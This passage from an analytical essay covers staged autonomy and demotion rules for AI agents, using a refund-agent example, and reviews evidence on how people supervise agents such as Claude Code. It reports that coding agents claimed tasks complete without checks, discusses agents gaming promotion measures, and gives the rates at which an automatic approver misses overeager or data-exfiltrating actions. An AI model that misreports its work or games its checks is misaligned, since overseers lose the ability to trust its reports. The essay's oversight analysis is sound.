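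The scheme doesn't specify how an agent with good results should be promoted. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a similar proposal, requires measured competence at the skill and a recorded human authorisation for promotion, while demotion is automatic. Larsen and Moghaddam propose that the headline measure for a pilot be the time an agent takes to reach full autonomy, checked against how often it regresses. That is a poor choice because it rewards managers for promoting agents quickly. A better idea is their rollback drill, in which a department practises returning to its old tools on the same day.

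Khan and K S provide the most direct evidence on whether agents' own reports can support a promotion. They examined one developer's sessions with coding agents between April and October 2026. Agents had marked 322 items on their to-do lists as complete after editing files. In 186 cases (57.8%), no check had run between the edit and the claim. The other 42.2% had some support, compared with the 95% that Khan and K S propose for L3, where agents build on one another's work.

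Even the 42.2% may be too high, since the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed. But the developer may have tested some work by hand, which the logs wouldn't show. One person's sessions can't establish how common the problem is, but they are enough to show that an agent's "completed" shouldn't be counted as a success. Khan and K S would demote an agent automatically if, for example, a model upgrade increased the share of unchecked work, but they haven't yet built the software to enforce this.

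Hsu and colleagues treat a higher tier as part of a limited claim that a bank makes about one deployed agent, not as a reward. The claim also specifies the agent's field of work, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. Failing any minimum requirement blocks the claim, however good the average results. One example agent must never invent a fact in a report. The claims in their examples last a month, or until a significant change to the model, the tools or the controls.

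An agent's tier depends on what its reviewers actually do. If an agent needs approval for every important action but the logs show staff approving everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues move it from T2 to T3, because it is effectively working without approval. They suggest testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect.

They also separate the agent's autonomy from the quality of the evidence. A bank can describe its agent from documents, test the agent itself, or have an independent assessor repeat the tests. The overall rating is the lowest rating of any part of the claim, so an excellent test of the agent's actions can't make up for an untested control. The independent assessor matters most for security, because an agent can't supply that evidence itself.

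### Two systems in operation

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took on real customer support work in stages. It first recorded how human operators handled cases, then suggested actions for them to accept or correct. Next, it carried out actions itself but left the closing step to an operator. Finally, it completed some cases alone. A new procedure takes about two weeks to go through these stages.

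A second model scores each action that affects a customer, and the system acts only if the score is high enough. The team sets the threshold so that operators would accept, for example, at least 90% of the actions it lets through. In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions alone and reduced operators' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds. Blind ratings showed no significant change in quality.

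Acceptance rates don't directly measure errors, because operators' preferences and optional steps accounted for 37.2% of the suggestions they rejected. Even so, a 90% target would be far too low for a shop that can tolerate only one leaked address in 4,000 replies. The results support setting separate permission levels for separate skills, since operators accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a chat but only 50.8% of suggested messages. When monitoring detects a problem with one kind of issue, the system returns to making suggestions for that kind alone. The trial measured ordinary service, so it provides no evidence about attacks.

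*AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that revises its own strategy. At first, a person approved each revision. From late August, a setting let the agent's revisions take effect once they passed automatic checks. By 2 October, the system had applied 56 of them on a paper account and a shadow account, each within about two minutes of being proposed. Only people could change the trading caps, the choice of model or the account keys. This is a working example of an agent whose authority can change within fixed limits, but 56 revisions in five weeks are too few to show that removing the approval was safe.

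### A ladder for the refund agent

The shop can combine these ideas for one skill, refunding broken goods. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 daily emails ask for such a refund and the average amount is 40 euros. The shop first sets the ceiling. The agent needs an employee's approval to refund more than 50 euros at once or more than 10,000 euros in a day. It may never refund more than the customer paid, refund another customer's order, or send money anywhere except the original payment method. The payment service enforces these rules, and the agent can't edit them or its own level.

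The daily limit is the hardest to choose. A limit of 2,000 euros covers 50 average refunds and, at 1 euro per review, saves about 50 euros of staff time. A limit of 10,000 euros covers 250 refunds and saves about 250 euros. In either case, an attacker who took full control for a day could steal 40 days' worth of savings. Since this ratio is the same for every limit, the shop can't choose one by comparing average costs and has to decide how much it could afford to lose before anyone noticed.

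Below the ceiling, the agent moves through four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Human review | Condition for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft refunds that nobody carries out | Staff decide each case without seeing the draft | 60 drafts in a row without an error |
| Approval | Propose refunds | An employee approves each one | 60 clean approvals and a manager's signature |
| Small refunds | Issue up to 20 euros each and 1,000 a day | A random 20% afterwards, and approval for anything larger | 150 clean reviews of refunds between 20 and 50 euros, and a manager's signature |
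| Full | Issue up to the ceiling | A random 5% afterwards | None |

The 60 and 150 come from applying the earlier rule to losses of 20 and 50 euros. At the small-refund level, staff still approve the larger amounts beforehand, so the agent builds a record on the refunds that the next level would let it issue. O'Brien's 40 euros would need an employee's approval at every level except the last. A mistaken request for 400 euros would fail at every level.

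Promoting this skill saves little if an employee still has to read every reply. Writing free-text replies is a separate skill, which could lose the shop 5,000 euros and needs a far longer trial. For straightforward refunds, the shop can therefore send a prewritten letter that contains only the amount and the order number. An email that raises any other question goes to an employee along with the agent's draft.

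Reviewers should examine the steps that led to a refund as well as the reply to the customer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why with a simulated refund desk. Its procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, and only then pay. When a refund is correct, the reply is the same whether or not eligibility was checked.

Mohammadi planted errors that left the reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind of error, but it flagged the matching error-free cases just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all the errors of these kinds and raised no false alarms in 100 clean cases. It was much worse at judging the replies. It always caught one of four invented promises to customers but almost never caught the other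 three. The shop could use such a model to check the steps of every refund, but it would still need people to read free-text replies.

Demotion should be automatic, because waiting for a manager's decision would leave the agent active while losses grew. Any of the following returns the agent to the approval level:

- the model, its instructions or its tools change
- a reviewer confirms a wrong refund in the random sample
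- the payment service refuses several of the agent's requests in one day
- a month passes without a manager renewing the level

Demotion after a single error would be infrequent and temporary for an agent that performs acceptably. Suppose the agent makes one wrong refund in 500, which the shop can easily afford. At the full level, staff read about 12 of its 250 daily refunds and catch 80% of the errors they see. They would find an error about once every 50 days, and 210 clean reviews would restore the agent to the full level. Even if the agent became much worse, staff reading a 5% sample would find an error after about 25 had occurred on average, and those 25 would cost at most 1,250 euros.

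Attackers could also cause a demotion by sending emails that provoke refused requests. That would cost the shop up to about 250 euros a day in extra reviews, so it should first suspend automatic refunds for the accounts involved.

### Gaming, cost and model updates

Using a measure to decide promotion can lead people and software to distort it. The agent could keep its record clean by referring every difficult complaint to staff, so the shop should also track how many it refers. Reviewers who want less work may approve too readily, which the shop can detect by planting errors. Customers may learn that claims below 50 euros get an immediate refund and take advantage of it. The agent's accuracy on honest complaints wouldn't show this, but a cluster of claims for 49 euros would be a warning. The daily limit restricts the loss in all these cases and in any the shop hasn't thought of.

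At 1 euro each, the 210 reviews needed to move the agent from the approval level to the full level cost less than the shop saves in one day at the full level. The other costs are harder to estimate, because the shop needs software that monitors every payment, records that the agent can't alter, and someone to investigate each demotion. A small shop might reasonably keep approving refunds by hand.

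Frequent model updates are a more serious obstacle. The 210 reviews might take only a day or two, but most of them could then concern a single faulty batch of lamps. If the shop spread each of the two trials over two weeks to avoid this, every update would keep the agent below the full level for about a month. With a new model every eight weeks, the agent would spend half its time below that level.

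Khan and K S would demote an agent if its measured results got worse, whereas Hsu and colleagues would void the claim whenever a model change could alter the behaviour they had tested. The case of Anthropic's incident-response agent supports Hsu and colleagues' stricter rule, because no measure of how well the agent investigated incidents would have detected its first message to another agent.

The shop can avoid most of the delay by running two versions at once. The old model keeps issuing its 250 refunds a day, while the new one starts in shadow mode and then proposes refunds for the 750 complaints that staff handle anyway. The shop switches when the new model has qualified for the same permission level. This works as long as the developer keeps the old version available.

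## How engineers and companies decide what to check

The refund agent's permission levels work only if employees read what it sends them. A reviewer who approved everything without looking could let a careless agent reach the full level within days, while one who distrusted every refund would keep a good agent from ever reaching it. The shop needs its staff to rely on the agent about as much as the agent's accuracy justifies.

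### Relying too much and too little

Researchers use the term "calibration" for this match between reliance and reliability. John Lee and Katrina See set out the idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. People who rely on a system more than its reliability justifies can miss errors, while those who rely on it too little can waste time redoing correct work. Lee and See add that trust should be specific, so that people rely on the parts of a system that work well and watch the parts that don't. At the shop, an employee might reasonably accept order numbers that software has matched to the customer's email, but read the free-text replies closely.

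A count of how often people accept a system's output can't show whether they are well calibrated. Suppose two employees each review 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and each approves 930:

| | Careful employee | Inattentive employee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds approved | 928 | 911 |
| Correct refunds rejected | 52 | 69 |
| Wrong refunds approved | 2 | 19 |
| Wrong refunds rejected | 18 | 1 |

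The inattentive employee rejects 70 refunds more or less at random and catches one of the 20 errors. The attentive employee catches 18. Both approve 93% of refunds, so to tell them apart, the shop has to record which refunds each one accepted and whether those refunds were right.

Even perfect calibration doesn't settle whether a check is worth its cost, since that also depends on the possible loss.

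### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less convinced, and pointed out that experienced users give Claude more freedom without intervening much more often.

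Part of the increase in interruptions may follow from the increase in auto-approval. People who approve every step can stop Claude by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Suppose that people who approve each step interrupt 1% of turns, that people who auto-approve interrupt 21%, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. With 20% of sessions on auto-approval, users would interrupt 5% of turns overall. With 40%, they would interrupt 9%. These overall rates match Anthropic's figures, even though nobody in the example became more watchful. The real gap between the two groups is probably narrower than 1% to 21%, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the two trends alone don't establish that experienced users supervise better.

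In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

The most favourable explanation for the growth in auto-approval is that Claude became reliable enough to justify it. Anthropic's data on its own employees partly support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures come closer than the others to measuring reliance and results together. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the averages don't show whether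 employees still intervened in the sessions that needed it.

Fatigue could produce the same trend. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Heavy use makes this more likely, and Anthropic later reported average use of 20 hours a week. Someone who is tired of clicking "approve" has a good reason to switch on auto-approval, whether or not she thinks Claude is reliable. The 93% figure alone is consistent with either of the shop's two employees, because even a perfect reviewer might approve more than 99% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

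Other explanations have nothing to do with trust or fatigue. New users start with manual approval because it is the default, and some may take a while to change a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked Claude Code may also have quit before their 750th session, so the remaining users would be more trusting even if nobody's habits changed. The February study doesn't count the harmful actions that users let through with and without auto-approval, so it can't establish how much each explanation contributes.

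People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

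Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. This is little reassurance for the shop, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is close to what the refund agent does 10,000 times a day. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a change before release and usually undo it afterwards.

Anthropic advises against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather ask whether people can notice problems and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits when customers let the agent work with fewer pauses, but the argument is reasonable for programming. It applies less well to the refund agent, which finishes a case in seconds and leaves nobody time to interrupt. The shop could hold each reply for an hour before sending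 it, but this would help only if somebody looked at the replies during that hour.

### Replacing the person who approves

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval fatigue. In this mode, a second model approves actions instead of the user, but many actions don't need its approval. Claude can read and search files freely because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control lets the user review and undo those edits. The second model checks shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer. When auto mode is turned on, Claude Code also suspends any standing permission to run arbitrary commands, because these could do the most damage.

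This division depends on what an action could do and whether the user could reverse it. The shop could divide the refund agent's work the same way, by checking payments and outgoing replies but not order lookups or drafts.

The automatic approver works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks suspicious, and the model then reconsiders the blocked actions more carefully. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside:

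| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send out data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets more than twice as many overeager actions through. For an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, the filter alone would block 85 and the full system would block four. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because an approver that constantly blocks good work would soon lead users to go back to running Claude without any checks.

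The full system's rate of mistaken blocks is known more precisely than its miss rate. It mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions, or about 40, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which the approver missed nine, so the 95% range is much wider, from roughly 9% to 30%.

The sample may also be unrepresentative because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out any that nobody noticed, and the approver could do worse on those if they were hard for both people and a model to spot.

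Willison cites a later figure of 11% for actions that auto mode would not have prevented. That is lower than 17% but within the earlier range, so the two figures alone don't show that the approver improved.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 52 actions an ordinary user would have approved. A user who refused 7% of requests at random would miss 93% of the dangerous ones, compared with 17% for auto mode, though a user who read every request carefully might miss fewer than auto mode does. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn the checks off, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, because he doesn't expect people who click "OK" every few steps to behave safely.

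A 17% miss rate matters more the more often the agent attempts something dangerous. If it did so once in 1,000 actions, then out of 100,000 actions, 100 would be dangerous, and the approver would stop 83 and miss 17. It would also block about 400 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. These false alarms disrupt little work, because Claude receives the reason for each refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. The user hears about refusals only after three in a row or 20 in a session.

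### What developers say in surveys

Surveys cover many more products and companies than Anthropic's data do, but they rely on people's own accounts of their checking. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran the largest. Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking software, published another in January. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November report by LeadDev on engineers and engineering managers in the United States and Europe. The report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

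| Survey | Respondents | Commercial interest | Answers on trust and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 30,903, of whom 14,304 answered the question on trust | Licenses technical data for use in AI | 48.0% trust output when they can easily verify it, and 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks |
| Sonar | 1,149 | Sells code checking | 96% don't fully trust AI code, and 48% always check it before committing it |
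| LeadDev | 377, of whom 325 finished | Sponsor sells AI code review | 82% say developers review most or all AI code by hand, and 14% have clear, consistent standards |

Stack Overflow announced that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, up from 31% the year before. The increase is largely meaningless because the answer options changed. The 2026 figure includes people who trust output only when they can easily verify it, an answer nearly half of the respondents chose. If trust means relying on something without checking it, those people were describing the opposite. Only 6.6% said they trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions at work.

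Respondents also seem to limit where they use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Programmers may be sensibly matching their trust to the task, since they can judge familiar code more easily and mistakes in a live system do more harm. The gap could also arise because companies restrict access to live systems or because programmers spend more of their time writing code. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

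Sonar's "verification gap" is the difference between the 96% of programmers who don't fully trust AI-written code and the 48% who always check it. This gap doesn't necessarily show that programmers check too little, because the two questions set very different standards. A careful programmer wouldn't fully trust her own code either, so the 96% includes people with only mild doubts. The 48% leaves out anyone who skips the check even occasionally, such as when an AI tool corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. A programmer who checked everything except trivial changes would therefore fall into the gap, even though her checking was well calibrated.

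The survey suggests one reason programmers might check too little. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 53% said that AI produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Such code takes more effort to check, but checking it is also more useful, so a sensible programmer might check it more or less than other code.

The pressure on reviewers has grown since then. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts AI's share of committed code at 65%, up from 42% in the earlier edition, and finds that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. Sonar sells verification software, so it has an interest in that finding. It also reports that users of its main product, SonarQube, were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code. But companies that buy such software may also be more careful in other ways, so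 the product may account for only part of the difference.

In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. With 377 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI code before merging it into the shared version, so in many organisations both agents and people evidently review it.

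Manual review may not be thorough, though. When reviewing AI code, 58% of respondents understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly know enough to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system and how much damage it could do. Kerner also reports that 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify the problems that an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms but not the problems the AI reviewer missed, which are the ones that reach customers.

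Most of these organisations couldn't tell whether their checking was well calibrated. Only 22% track escaped defects, which are errors that get past review into the live product, while 30% track how much AI text they pay for. An organisation that doesn't count escaped defects may know that its reviewers approve 93% of changes, but not whether they resemble the shop's careful employee or the inattentive one. Its reviewers also get little feedback about which of their approvals were wrong.

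Outside evidence on reviewers' behaviour gives a somewhat better impression of them. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper on firms that use AI coding agents. The time these firms took to review proposed changes rose by 49%, although the volume of code rose by at most 30%. The rate of formal requests to revise a change nearly doubled from 13%. Reviewers who were approving everything by reflex would not have asked for more revisions. But the figures don't show what share of the errors reviewers caught. If the number of faulty changes tripled while requests for revision doubled, more faults would get through than before.

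Tests suggest that reviewers have plenty of security flaws to find in AI-generated code. Veracode, which sells security testing, tracked more than 100 models for a year. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that the share of AI-generated code passing the company's security tests had stopped improving. A programmer who relaxed her security checks because newer models wrote more fluent code would have become less well calibrated. However, the tests are designed to expose weaknesses, so the 44% failure rate isn't an estimate of the share of real changes that are unsafe.

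### Companies that build or sell the tools

AI companies know more about their models than their customers do, so how they use those models is informative. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

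Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that the news site Infobae described in October. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

That growth limits how thoroughly people can review code. If a colleague needed 20 minutes to read one engineer's daily code in 2024, she would need 15 hours to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Engineers must read much faster, read only part of the code, or leave much of the checking to software. Any of these could be reasonable. A few lines that control access to customer data deserve more attention than thousands of lines of automatically generated tests, and a company can direct its reviewers accordingly.

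CodeRabbit has described such a policy for its own engineers. Most low-risk, low-impact changes go out without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer responsible for that area, regardless of who or what wrote them. CodeRabbit also tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person must review that engineer's later changes until the record improves, much as the refund agent loses permissions after an error.

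Calibration requires deciding how closely to check and then counting what went wrong, and CodeRabbit does both. But Gill gave no figures on the results, and CodeRabbit would benefit if other companies replaced human reviewers with its product. The policy also depends on recognising risky changes in advance, and 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention.

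### Whether alignment claims affect checking

None of these surveys and company accounts cites a developer's alignment claim as a reason to check less. Programmers told Stack Overflow that their trust depended on how easily they could verify the output and how important the task was. Gill's rule depends on the damage a change could do. Google builds its own models, but its engineers still approve AI code.

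Auto mode is the closest thing to an exception. Anthropic tuned the approver to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, which it had real examples of, rather than models with goals of their own, which it had never observed. So its view of the model's alignment influenced what the check focuses on. Anthropic still kept the check, and the approver is meant to block a dangerous action whatever caused it.

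Stack Overflow's survey is weak evidence that alignment claims have no influence, because its question on trust didn't offer "the developer reports that the model is well aligned" as an answer. The claims may also have an indirect effect. A company might pick a model partly because of its system card, then check the output less closely because it thinks the model is safe. Its engineers could honestly say that they decide what to check by risk, even if they underestimate that risk.

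Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same refunds from the same agent, including some planted errors, and telling only one group that the agent's model was its developer's best aligned so far. If that group caught fewer of the errors, the claim would have made people check less carefully without making the refunds more accurate.
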